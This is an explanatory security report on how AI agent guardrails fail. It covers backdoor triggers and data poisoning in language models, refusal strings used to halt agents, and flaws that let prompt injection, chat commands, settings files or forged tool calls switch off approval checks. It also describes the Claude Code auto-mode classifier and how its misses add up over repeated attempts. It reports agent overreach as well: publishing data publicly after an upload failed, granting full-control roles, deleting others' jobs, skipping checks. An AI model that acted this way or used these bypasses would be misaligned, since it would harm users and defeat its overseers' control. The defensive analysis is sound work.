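*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) reports that the trigger in *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) could be ordinary context, such as the current year in the system prompt, so a model could be helpful during evaluation and harmful after release. *SilentCall* (2026) reports that the behaviour also persisted through later safety training. A developer therefore can't assume that further safety training will remove a backdoor from a model of unknown origin.

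Both papers assumed an attacker with considerable control over training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested how much control an attacker needs to plant a trigger. The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. One hundred were too few, but 250 planted the trigger at every size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. An attacker planting text on the public web therefore needs a few hundred pages rather than a fixed share of the training text.

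In that main experiment, the trigger made the model produce random text, which would disrupt an agent but not remove its limits. Souly and colleagues tested compliance with harmful requests only in fine-tuning, the smaller round of training that adapts a finished model. There too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The fine-tuning test is closer to the case of a refund agent, because a company that fine-tunes a model on old tickets lets customers write part of the training data. A customer would still need some way to influence the answers paired with those tickets. In another experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a trigger that made a model switch from English to German.

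Detection has improved, mostly for simple triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results of a Microsoft scanner that makes a model reproduce memorised training examples and looks for strings that recur in them. The scanner then tests which of these strings disturb the model's output and internal attention. It identified 36 of 41 models with a planted fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That clean sample is small: a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still raise no false alarms on 13 models about 5% of the time. The tested models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the scanner offers no formal guarantee.

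Other methods try to detect when a trigger takes effect instead of searching for the trigger itself. The same paper reports that, in laboratory-made sleeper agents, simple classifiers could use a model's internal activity to detect almost perfectly when it was about to misbehave, without knowing the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features in two small models that identified triggered prompts nearly perfectly, but some of those features did not control the behaviour, so suppressing the features a detector finds may not stop it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produced a list of words related to the theme of a known trigger, but none of them activated the hidden behaviour. The list would give an investigator a lead, but a tester who only tried those words would have missed the behaviour.

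Triggers also don't have to be single strings. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which the trigger was a set of fragments spread across a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) says that varying triggers remain difficult to detect. *SilentCall* describes backdoored agents that make a hidden tool call while giving the user the usual answer, so a test that compares only replies will miss them.

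For an agent with open weights, reviewers should find out who trained the model and who could write to the fine-tuning data. They should then scan the model for hidden triggers and compare its tool calls across contexts that differ in details such as date, company name and deployment status. With a hosted model, they can only compare tool calls and use whatever the provider discloses. These checks can prove that a trigger exists but can't rule one out, because there are too many possible inputs to test and whoever planted a trigger would have chosen one that is unlikely to come up.

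### Keys trained in on purpose, and passwords in prompts

Some developers have proposed using the same mechanism to control access. In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) wanted a single model that would answer a doctor's questions in full but refuse the same questions from the public. Training a separate model for each group is expensive, and they argued that an external filter would reject too many answers that mix permitted and restricted knowledge. They instead used a backdoor trigger, a string of ten random tokens that an authorised user places in the system prompt. For restricted questions, they trained the model to prefer a detailed answer when the trigger was present and a refusal when it was absent.

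A secret string can also work without any training. The developers write a password into the system prompt and instruct the model to lift the $200 limit for anyone who supplies it. This is the same method as the demonstration phrase, except that the password uses random characters instead of ordinary words.

Randomness does solve the problem of guessing. A random 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. At a billion guesses a second, an attacker would need about 5 × 10²¹ years on average to find it. A string of ten random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 is even harder to guess, with about 2¹⁵⁰ combinations.

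But an attacker doesn't have to guess a key that the agent can leak. The password in the system prompt is in the context of every conversation, because the model needs it there to compare with what the user types. The model might quote its instructions in a reply, or include the password in the arguments of a tool call, such as a web search or an e-mail. The harness may also copy the whole context into a log that dozens of employees and a monitoring company can read. Suppose that one ticket in 100,000 draws the password out, and that the company handles 1,000 tickets a day. The probability of at least one leak after n tickets is:

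1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

The probability that the password has leaked passes 50% after about 70 days. This doesn't depend on the password's length, so a 256-bit password leaks just as fast as a shorter one.

If a secret string leaks, anyone who has it can use it, because the model checks only that the string is present. The string also permits more than its owner intended. If a manager supplies it to approve one refund, it stays in the context while the model reads the next tool result, and the limit is still lifted for any instruction in that result. An approval tied to one action does not have this problem.

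A trained-in key avoids constant exposure because it stays out of the context until somebody uses it, but it is harder to replace if it leaks. Replacing a leaked password takes one edit to the system prompt, while replacing a trained-in key means training the model again. The guessing calculation also assumes that only the exact key works. Password software can guarantee that by comparing characters, but a neural network learns an association that may extend to other strings, so the number of possible keys is a poor guide to how many strings will work. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also drew harmful responses from backdoored models. In the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, similar but incorrect triggers rarely worked. The difference may come from training, since Souly and colleagues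 trained the model to refuse harmful questions that lacked the trigger.

Passwords in prompts are easy to find. A reviewer can search the system prompt, tool descriptions, stored memory and fine-tuning data for random-looking strings and for sentences that make a permission depend on a word or code. To see where a secret ends up, the reviewer can replace it with a unique dummy value in a test system, run a varied set of tickets, and search every reply, tool call and log for that value. A match shows a leak, but the search can miss encoded or partial copies, and it cannot find copies of the real secret that people made before the test. A password that has ever been in a model's context is best treated as public.

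### Strings that make a model stop

In September 2025, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* offered developers a test string that can only make a model more cautious. Developers could send it as a prompt to check how their software handles a refusal. They need to check this because Anthropic's application programming interface, through which other companies' software uses its Claude models, can cut off an answer partway when a safety classifier flags it.

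Anyone else could send the string too. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that it worked from any part of the context, including a support ticket, a retrieved document or a tool's output. If the harness stored the conversation and resent it with each request, one message could block every later turn until somebody removed it. *Blocking Claude*, by aphyr, describes adding the string to every page of a blog to keep Claude away. *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026) gives an unverified account of an agent whose session ended each time it fetched a Wikipedia talk page where somebody had left the string.

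Frichette reports that Anthropic had disabled this behaviour by May 2026, and the Anthropic page no longer includes a test string. But any text that reliably triggers a provider's safety system will have the same effect as a reserved string, and defenders have begun to use such text.

Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) tested whether hidden text can stop attacking agents. Tracebit sells decoy credentials that raise an alarm when an intruder reads them, and it hid text on restricted topics inside one of these decoys. Five leading models tried to take over a simulated company's cloud account in a total of 152 runs. On average, they gained full administrator access in 57% of the runs without the decoy and 5% of those with it. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 93% to zero. The comparison runs had no decoy, so they don't separate the effect of the text from that of an ordinary decoy, and the result comes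 from a company that has since added the feature to its product. Still, the drop is large enough to leave little doubt that a short text can halt a capable agent mid-task.

Schneier (2026) pointed out in August, in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, that the method works only against agents that have guardrails. A company's own agents have guardrails too. Tracebit suggests choosing text that affects models the company doesn't use, and placing it where only an intruder searching everything would find it. An outsider who wants to stop the refund agent can ignore both precautions and put the text in a ticket.

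If a string stops only the refund agent, customers wait for their refunds. Stopping a model that performs a safety check does more damage. Suppose a guard model reads each ticket for signs of fraud, and the harness pays the refund unless the model flags the ticket. If a ticket contains a string that makes the guard model refuse to answer, the model flags nothing and the harness pays without a fraud check. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* describes this risk for AI auditors and evaluators, and warns that the record of a stopped run can look like a normal completion.

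Monitoring that only counts errors is also likely to miss these refusals. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a refusal arrives as a successful response with its own stop code. The page recommends recording refusals as a separate signal and retrying on another model, with a separate retry setting for model calls made from inside a tool. The harness should also clear the offending message from the context and keep each customer's ticket in its own context, so that one customer can't block another. When a check gives no verdict, the harness should fail closed and refuse the payment.

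A reviewer can test this without any special string by sending the harness a simulated refusal at each point where it calls a model and watching what happens to the payment. This can show that a check interrupted by a refusal never releases money, but not that outsiders are unable to stop the agent, because a provider's classifiers will always flag some text and may flag different text after the next update.

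## Commands, settings and flags that switch checks off

A chat command, a settings file or an argument in a tool call can turn off a check in the software around the model without changing what the model does. Even a model that ignores every false claim and hidden string can't prevent this. Reviewers have to find these switches by reading code and configuration.

### Why people build them

Claude Code, Anthropic's software-development agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users who tire of the questions can turn off nearly all of them by starting a session in bypass mode, or click "don't ask again" for one kind of command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed commands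 that control a computer. The 62% includes people who may have turned off only a few questions, so it doesn't show how many work with no checks at all.

People switch off an agent's requests for approval because they say yes to 97% of them, and a day's work can bring dozens or hundreds. An agent that works overnight, as some do at the self-driving company Nuro, would stop at the first request and wait until morning. The payroll company Gusto adopted Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in the user's place, because constant requests were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. These figures cover a single coding product, and Anthropic published them to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had a reason to choose numbers that make manual approval look bad.

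Many users grant standing permissions that are broader than they look. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval, and the share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send data just as a shell command can, and Anthropic treats the two rules as essentially equivalent.

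Teams want switches for tests and demonstrations, and also to correct a mistake quickly or keep serving customers while the approval system is down. A manager who approves forty routine refunds a day will soon ask for a "don't ask again" button. These requests are reasonable, and a team that refuses all of them will probably find that somebody has built a workaround. The harm a switch can do depends largely on who can use it.

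### Commands typed into a chat

People often talk to an agent through a messaging app, so developers let them control it from there too. The harness searches each message for commands and carries them out itself. For example, OpenClaw, an open-source agent that connects to services such as Telegram and Slack, has an "elevated" directive. When a user types it, the agent's shell commands run outside the sandbox, the isolated environment that normally contains them. The directive's strongest setting also skips approval. OpenClaw accepts the directive only from senders the owner has listed. Because the harness carries out the directive itself, the model can't be trained to refuse it.

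A list of permitted senders protects the agent only if the harness correctly identifies who sent each message. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) examines the security advisories that researchers had filed against OpenClaw. In 13 of them, the code for a messaging service checked the list against a name that the sender could change. On Nextcloud Talk, for example, anyone could pass the check by taking a listed person's display name. On Telegram, a stranger had to wait until a listed person gave up their username, and could then claim it. Both services also give each account a permanent identifier, which OpenClaw now checks instead.

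OpenClaw's developers had an automated test confirming that Telegram messages from a listed username got through. This was a security flaw, but the passing test made it look like a working feature. The fix kept the test but reversed its expected result, so it now passes only if those messages are blocked. Reviewers can search a project's tests for any that confirm a check lets something through, then ask whether it should.

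A different kind of mistake let people without approval rights approve commands. OpenClaw can hold a shell command until somebody approves it, and a program that sent an approval directly needed a permission called "operator.approvals". GitLab's *GHSA-mqpw-46fh-299h* (2026) reports that a program without that permission could send the approval command in a chat message instead. The chat handler forwarded the approval through an internal client with full privileges, so the function that recorded approvals accepted it. This made the chat handler a confused deputy, although no language model was involved in the mistake. NVD (2026), the US government's vulnerability database, lists the flaw as CVE-2026-28473.

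OpenClaw fixed this flaw in version 2026.2.2, but similar gaps kept appearing elsewhere. *CVE-2026-35631* (2026), in the open vulnerability database OSV, describes internal chat commands that didn't check for administrator rights before changing how the system ran. *CVE-2026-35669* (2026), also in OSV, describes web routes for plugins that gave callers administrator rights regardless of the rights they already had.

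The gap most similar to the original came in May. OpenClaw judged commands from outside messaging services differently from commands sent by its own client programs. GitLab's *GHSA-hw9r-h9mr-4jff* (2026) explains that a client's chat request could inherit an outside route, so OpenClaw treated it as an outside command and no longer blocked it when the client lacked permission. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-35674* (2026), a client that could only write messages could use this to change plugins, settings and allowlists, which could give it several other ways to switch checks off. The flaw didn't affect some older-style connections that use a shared secret, but only because OpenClaw already gives anyone with that secret full control.

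| Flaw | What skipped the permission check | Fixed in OpenClaw version |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-28473 | The chat command for approvals used the harness's own privileges | 2026.2.2 |
| CVE-2026-35631 | Internal chat commands did not ask for administrator rights | 2026.3.22 |
| CVE-2026-35669 | Plugin web routes granted administrator rights to callers | 2026.3.25 |
| CVE-2026-35674 | A client's chat request passed as an outside command | 2026.5.18 |

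If developers add a permission check to each route separately, any route they forget is unprotected. It's safer to put the check inside the function that records the approval, and to pass that function the original caller's identity, not the forwarding component's. To test this, a reviewer can list every function that relaxes a guardrail and every route that reaches it, then try each route with the least privileged account that can use it.

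Suppose managers approve the refund agent's large refunds by typing a command into the ticket's conversation, where the customer can also write. Unless the harness checks which account sent the command, the customer can type it and approve the $1,900 refund, even if the model never reads the message.

### Settings files the agent can write

Software-development agents edit files, and their own settings are usually stored in files. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes how this affected its coding assistant, Copilot, in Microsoft's editor VS Code. When Copilot edited a file, VS Code showed the change with buttons to keep or undo it, but the change was already saved to disk. Because VS Code reloaded some settings as soon as their file changed, a new setting could take effect before the user had looked at it.

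The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that text planted in material an AI agent read could get it to change a settings file in the project folder. With the new setting, all later tool calls were approved automatically. The approval prompt worked as designed, but the agent had permission to edit the setting that turned it off. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security reported a similar flaw.

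Microsoft published a fix for CVE-2025-53773 on 12 August 2025, in version 17.14.12 of Visual Studio 2022, and rated the flaw's severity 7.8 out of 10. GCVE's *MSRC_CVE-2025-53773* (2025) reproduces the advisory, which credits Rehberger, Vervier and Ari Marzuk. The advisory classifies the problem as command injection and doesn't mention settings. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* is equally brief and adds only that an attacker could run code on the local machine. The researchers' longer accounts are worth reading, because a team that reads only these entries would install the update without learning to look for the same weakness in its own agent.

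GitHub describes two later changes to VS Code. The first stops the agent from editing files outside the workspace, the folder that holds the current project. This alone would not have stopped Rehberger's attack, because the settings file he used was inside the workspace. The second asks the user to confirm edits to sensitive files, such as configuration files, and was available only in the editor's preview version when GitHub published its post. It blocks this kind of attack as long as the list of sensitive files is complete and the user reads the confirmation request.

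Microsoft has since fixed other flaws that let an attacker bypass a security feature in the same products. stack.watch's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) records one from November 2025, and STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2026) records another from May 2026, with a severity of 8.8. Neither entry identifies the bypassed feature, so neither is evidence that the settings problem returned.

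OpenClaw let callers rewrite its approval policy through the same route they used to run commands. Suwansathit and colleagues explain that the developers had assumed anyone allowed to request a command could also be trusted to change the approval rules. Another flaw let the agent's tools send OpenClaw's access token to a server chosen by an attacker. With that token, the attacker could add a program to the approved list and have OpenClaw run it. The developers removed the policy commands from the route, and the researchers recommend a separate, more trusted protocol for changing approval rules remotely.

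Claude Code does not let a repository's settings turn on auto mode. A repository is a project's files and their history, which people routinely download from strangers, and it can include settings for the agent. If those settings could choose the mode, whoever wrote the downloaded code would decide how closely the agent is checked on the user's computer. Auto mode also ignores a user's broadest allow-rules, such as one that allows any Python program, because they would let commands skip the classifier. Those rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode, so a reviewer has to test each mode separately. An administrator can set the default mode for a whole organisation, or turn auto mode off, through centrally managed settings.

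Moving the refund agent's $200 limit from the prompt to a settings file helps only if the agent can't write to that file. If the agent saves draft replies in the same folder, its file tool can probably overwrite the limit too, and a customer could ask it to in a ticket. Marking the file as read-only isn't enough if the agent's account can remove the mark.

### Arguments the agent writes itself

An agent can turn off a check without anyone's help if one of its tools has an argument that does so. Git, the program that most software teams use to track changes, can run a project's checks before it records a change, and it has a standard option for skipping them. Programmers use this option when a check is broken, but a coding agent may use it to get rid of the error when its own change fails a check.

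Suppose the refund agent's payment tool blocks a second refund on the same order, but has an optional argument that skips this check, which the developers added so that staff could correct mistakes. A customer who has forgotten the first refund asks for it again. The tool call fails, and the error message mentions the argument. The model retries with the argument, and the second refund goes through. Everyone in this example acted in good faith, but a dishonest customer would only need to find out which requests make the first call fail.

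Anthropic describes two related incidents from its own offices. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. In the other, an employee asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account. A single value made each action dangerous: the destination of the report in the first and the name of the role in the second. Auto mode blocked both. Anthropic picked these incidents to show its classifier working, so they don't show how often an agent chooses a riskier argument or how often the classifier misses one.

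Developers sometimes respond with a list of forbidden arguments, but programs often accept more than one spelling of an argument. OpenClaw had such a list for command-line programs that were otherwise safe. Many of these programs accept shortened option names, but the check looked only for the full names and allowed anything it didn't recognise. The repaired version works out which option an abbreviation stands for before consulting the list, and refuses unknown or ambiguous ones. Suwansathit and colleagues found related mistakes in how OpenClaw read line breaks and programs that contain other programs. In each case, the check interpreted the command's text differently from the computer that ran it.

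Some of OpenClaw's sandbox settings could also remove the sandbox's protection, because OpenClaw passed them unchecked to Docker, the program that runs the sandbox. Certain values gave the sandbox control over Docker itself or direct access to the host computer's network. Suwansathit and colleagues list several ways an attacker might supply such values, including a malicious plugin and an agent session that could write to the settings. The fix added 691 lines of code and removed six, which they take as a sign that the isolation had come entirely from Docker's defaults.

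A tool doesn't need a list of forbidden arguments if the model can't supply them. For the refund agent, staff corrections can go through a separate tool that requires a staff login, and the harness can reject any argument that isn't on a short list of permitted ones. The error message should state why the payment failed without suggesting a way around the check. A reviewer can check what the most permissive value would do for each argument the model may fill in, including destinations, roles and file paths. The reviewer can also search the logs for calls that failed and then succeeded with one argument changed.

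### Tool calls that no model made

Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi found several harnesses that would run a tool call without verifying that the model had made it. They named the attack CoreBreak, and Straiker lists their talk at the Black Hat security conference for 5 August 2026. *CoreBreak*, a post on the blog trackr.live, connects the talk to four flaws in products from Amazon, Google and Vercel, which makes tools for web developers.

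AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) describes a flaw that let a logged-in user run an agent's tools directly. If the last message in the user's request already contained a tool call, the harness ran the tool without querying the model. The user could reach only the tools that the developer had set up for that agent, but a refund agent's tools include the payment tool. AWS now rejects such requests on its own servers and says it had fixed the managed service by 31 July.

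Google's flaw affected approvals in its Agent Development Kit, a set of software parts for building agents. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), an attacker who could insert events into a session's history could forge the response that confirms a tool call. The software didn't check whether the tool belonged to the agent, whether it needed confirmation, or whether the confirmed arguments matched the original ones. In the refund agent, a manager might approve a refund of $210 while the payment tool receives a request for $1,900. The company's record of the approval wouldn't prove what the manager had approved.

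Vercel's flaw was in the connection between a sandbox and tools outside it. NVD's *CVE-2026-64651 Detail* reports that the software accepted requests from any process whose command line contained the location of an approved helper program. Hostile code in the sandbox could meet this condition and call tools that look up secrets or deploy software. The attack required Linux, an active session with such tools, and hostile code already running in the sandbox, for instance in a downloaded package. Debian's *CVE-2026-64650* describes the same weakness in a second Vercel package.

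Vercel's fix for the first package shows one way to prove that a model turn took place. The connection now accepts a request only if it carries a short-lived, single-use authorisation that matches the exact tool name and input of a tool call the software observed the model make. This prevents anyone from reusing an old authorisation or applying a copied one to a different amount.

According to trackr.live, Vercel released its patched packages on 10 July and Google fixed its Python kit in version 2.5.0 on 16 July. The blog found no public sign that anybody had used the flaws in a real attack. But it notes that Amazon's fix doesn't cover Strands, an open-source kit for building agents. As of early August, the Python version of Strands still ran a tool call directly if it was the last message in the history, so that an interrupted agent could resume. The Strands documentation tells developers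 to treat the history as trusted, so a developer who passes a customer's structured messages into it has to reject any tool calls they contain.

None of the guardrails inside the model can stop such an attack, because the model never runs. A guard model that reads only the model's input and output can't stop it either. A gate at the payment tool still works if it checks every call, wherever the call came from. Proof that a call came from the model can't replace that gate, because a model misled by a customer will still produce a genuine tool call.

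A reviewer can test a harness by sending it a request containing a call to a tool that doesn't exist. The harness should reject the request before it tries to run anything. In the logs, each executed call should match a call the model produced earlier in the same turn, with the same tool and arguments. Checking only that the model ran at some point would miss a forged call later in a long session. Missing log entries can make real calls look forged, so the reviewer should first confirm that the system records every model output.

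### Recurring causes in OpenClaw's advisories

OpenClaw became popular within weeks of its relaunch in January 2026, before its developers had a mature process for handling security reports. Suwansathit and colleagues first counted 190 advisories in February, and the total had reached 470 by 15 April. They sorted the advisories by the part of the software where the fault occurred.

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories by February | Advisories by April |
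|---|---|---|
| Gateway, the central server that connects the other parts | 40 | 121 |
| Connections to messaging services | 35 | 119 |
| Rules for allowing shell commands | 46 | 77 |
| Tools and how the agent calls them | 40 | 69 |
| Sandbox | 17 | 39 |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 |
| The model's context | 5 | 11 |
| Other parts | 0 | 6 |

The study traces many of these flaws to what it calls a closed-world assumption, in which programmers write each part as if its input could come only from a known and cooperative source. They wrote the command rules assuming that a command's text would reveal what it did, and the messaging code assuming that a name would keep belonging to the same person. For one telephone service, OpenClaw's developers had documented an option to accept messages without verifying their signatures, and described it as "less secure".

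OpenClaw also made trust decisions separately in each place that needed one. Each of its 15 connections to messaging services had its own code for recognising permitted senders, and programmers working on different connections made the same mistake about names. Separate checks also made it hard to see how flaws combined. The advisories for the leaked access token and the editable approval policy were each rated moderate or high, but together the flaws let an attacker go from a tool call to running code on the host. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend a single policy boundary that takes into account who started a request, the command requested and its arguments.

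Only 11 of the 470 advisories concern the model's context, which suggests that a team focused only on prompt injection could miss most of its exposure. The count probably understates the model's share, because researchers file advisories for faults that a programmer can repair, and few would file one each time a prompt injection in an e-mail succeeds. The percentages also depend on where researchers chose to look in one unusual project. The causes are more likely to apply elsewhere, since the three CoreBreak vendors each trusted a request because of how it looked, in code unrelated to OpenClaw.

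### An audit table for the refund agent

An audit of these switches should record what each one disables, who can write to it, by which channel, and when it expires. The question of who can write needs some care, because access can be indirect. Let D be everyone and everything that can change a switch directly, including programs, and T everyone whose text can enter the agent's context. The full set of possible writers, W, is:

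W = D ∪ T if the agent is in D, and W = D otherwise.

The switch fails the audit if anyone or anything without permission to relax the check can change the switch, either directly or through text the agent reads. A settings file that only developers and the agent can edit therefore counts as open to customers, because the agent reads tickets that customers write.

The table covers the refund agent before any repairs, with the switches from the examples above.

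| Switch | What it disables | Who can write to it | Channel | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration phrase in the prompt | The $200 limit | Anyone whose text reaches the context | Tickets, order notes, web pages | When a developer deletes the sentence |
| Approval command in the ticket's conversation | The manager's decision on one refund | Managers and the customer | Chat messages | Once someone approves or refuses the refund |
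| Limit in a settings file | The $200 limit for every customer | Developers, the agent and anyone whose text it reads | The agent's file tool | When someone restores the file |
| Argument that skips the repeat-refund check | The rule against refunding an order twice | The agent and anyone whose text it reads | Payment tool calls | After one call, but the agent can send it again |
| Message history that the customer's browser supplies | The written instructions and any check that depends on the model running | Any customer who can use the chat | Structured web requests | When the harness starts rejecting supplied tool calls |
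| "Don't ask again" on the approval screen | Approval of later refunds above $200 | Managers | The manager's logged-in session | Never, unless a manager withdraws it |

To fill in such a table, a reviewer can start from each guardrail and look for every condition under which the code skips it. Useful places to search are command parsers, configuration files, environment variables, tool arguments and the code that resumes an interrupted run. Searching for names that contain "skip", "force", "bypass", "test" or "auto" is a quick first step, but it misses switches that look like ordinary settings, such as a destination or a role. If nobody on the team can say who writes to a switch, the reviewer should enter "unknown" and assume that anyone can.

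The "don't ask again" button is the only switch here that only authorized people can use. It still needs fixing, because a manager who clicks it after a $210 refund also approves the $1,900 one and all of next year's refunds. The approval command covers only one refund, but a customer can type it.

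## Guard models and human approvers who read the agent's account

Managers click "don't ask again" because approving refunds is dull, repetitive work. A developer might give that work to a guard model instead, but the customer or the agent may have written most of the text the guard reads. If a customer falsely claims in a ticket that a manager has agreed to a refund, the claim can mislead a guard that reads the ticket as well as the agent. The agent can also repeat the claim in its own words. If it writes "the manager has approved this" next to a request for $1,900, the guard receives what looks like a colleague's report, with nothing to show that the claim came from a customer's ticket.

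*Gaming the Judge* (2026) measured how far an agent's account can sway a model that judges its work. The researchers took 800 records of agents doing web tasks and rewrote the agents' reasoning, but left every action and result unchanged. This raised the rate at which leading models wrongly accepted an agent's work by up to 90%. Invented signs of progress misled the judges more than changes of style did. Better prompts and more computing time for the judges helped but did not solve the problem. The judges were scoring agents' performance, so the 90% figure is a poor guide to how often a guard would approve a bad payment.

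One remedy is to withhold the agent's account from the guard model. Anthropic did this in Claude Code's auto mode and has published the design and error rates.

### The route an action takes through auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the version of March 2026, which sorted the agent's actions into three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run at once. So do commands that match a user's own narrow allow-rules.
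2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because the user can inspect them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and edits elsewhere on the computer.

On its own, the second tier would let an agent rewrite any settings stored in the project, which is the weakness Rehberger found in Copilot. Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, makes an exception for protected files, including Claude Code's settings. Edits to these files go to the classifier even if a user's rule allows them. Anthropic also warns that, in the first tier, a narrow rule can allow a command with a destructive argument that the rule's writer did not foresee. It offers a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the classifier.

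The classifier is a separate model that works in two stages. It first gives a one-token verdict, block or allow, and is instructed to block when in doubt. Most actions pass this stage and run with little delay. If the first stage blocks an action, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and its second verdict is final.

The auto mode classifier is instructed to judge what a command would really do, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should evaluate the script's contents. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user approves it. In one incident adapted from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked the agent to cancel "my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode should block that deletion because the job might have belonged to somebody else.

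### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work. The second was 52 real cases of overreach, in which the agent was trying to help but did more than the user had authorised. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak private data, many of them disguised.

| | Harmless calls blocked (%) | Overreaching actions missed (%) | Synthetic leaks missed (%) |
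|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5 | 6.6 | 1.8 |
| Both stages | 0.4 | 17 | 5.7 |

The second stage removes about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but it also lets through about 11% of the overreaching actions that the first stage caught. Anthropic accepted these misses to keep interruptions rare.

Even at 0.4%, a session with 200 such calls would have a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block, if the errors are independent. Claude Code therefore lets the session continue after a block. The agent receives the refusal as a tool result, with an instruction to find a safer way to do the task and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

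The 17% is the least certain of these figures. It is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30% (a 95% confidence interval). The rate may well be worse on new cases, because the test set includes only actions that an employee refused or that were flagged afterwards, which leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the same set to tune the first stage.

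Misses add up when an agent keeps trying. If each attempt has a 17% chance of getting through, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.17)³ ≈ 0.43

An agent can make three consecutive attempts before Claude Code turns to the user. The chance would be 25% at the low end of the confidence interval and 66% at the high end. Real attempts are not independent, because a classifier that has blocked a command will probably block a near copy. An attempt to reach the same result by a different route is closer to independent.

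In March, a run with no user to ask ended when it reached the limit. According to the current documentation, the blocked action fails but Claude keeps working, so it can keep trying. On the same assumptions, the chance that at least one of ten attempts would get through is 84%. A team that runs agents overnight should decide for itself how many refusals end a run.

### What Anthropic removed from the classifier's view

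Claude Code gives its classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's prose, including descriptions of its tool calls, and everything the tools returned. The agent therefore can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and text on a web page can't reach the classifier directly. Suppose the agent follows an instruction in a file to send the project's passwords to a website. The classifier sees a command that sends passwords to an outside address, which the user did not request, and can block it for that reason alone, without seeing the file.

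Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. It did worse on the overreach cases when it also read the agent's prose and the tool results, perhaps because a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less influence. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for these variants, and 52 cases are too few to show small differences reliably.

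The agent still reads tool results, but a separate probe scans them first and adds a warning if they look like an attempt to take control of the agent. An attacker has to get past the probe, mislead the agent, and get it to make a tool call that the classifier accepts. The classifier doesn't read the tool results themselves, but some of their text can still reach it if the agent copies that text into a tool call's arguments.

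The current classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent. This file usually comes with the project's repository, so whoever wrote the repository may have written it too. Anthropic doesn't let a repository supply the classifier's rule settings or turn on auto mode. But its CLAUDE.md can still influence the classifier's verdict, so users should read that file before they let an agent work on downloaded code.

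### Approvals that do not cover the action

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the conversation as consent. For example, a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent tried a force-push, a command that overwrites the project's shared history. The classifier treated the user's request as permission. In another kind of miss, the user had approved one similar action earlier, and the classifier applied that approval to the new one.

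The refund agent makes the same mistake when it takes "clear the backlog" as permission for large refunds. Removing the agent's prose doesn't help, because the classifier misreads the user's own words. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no rewording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Other researchers have found similar misses. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites AmPermBench, a test of deliberately ambiguous requests, in which automated permission systems let some overreaching actions through.

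Under the rules Anthropic now documents, the user's message must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as which branch a force-push will overwrite. General permission to force-push is not enough. An approval normally covers one action, and some blocks, called hard denials, stay in place whatever the user writes. These rules are sensible, but a model still has to apply them to a conversation, and the March figures don't measure how well it applies the current ones.

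Prohibitions in the conversation can fail too. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban. But it rereads the ban from the conversation at every check, and Claude Code condenses long conversations to save space. If the condensed version leaves out that message, the classifier stops enforcing the ban. For anything that needs a guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which ordinary code enforces.

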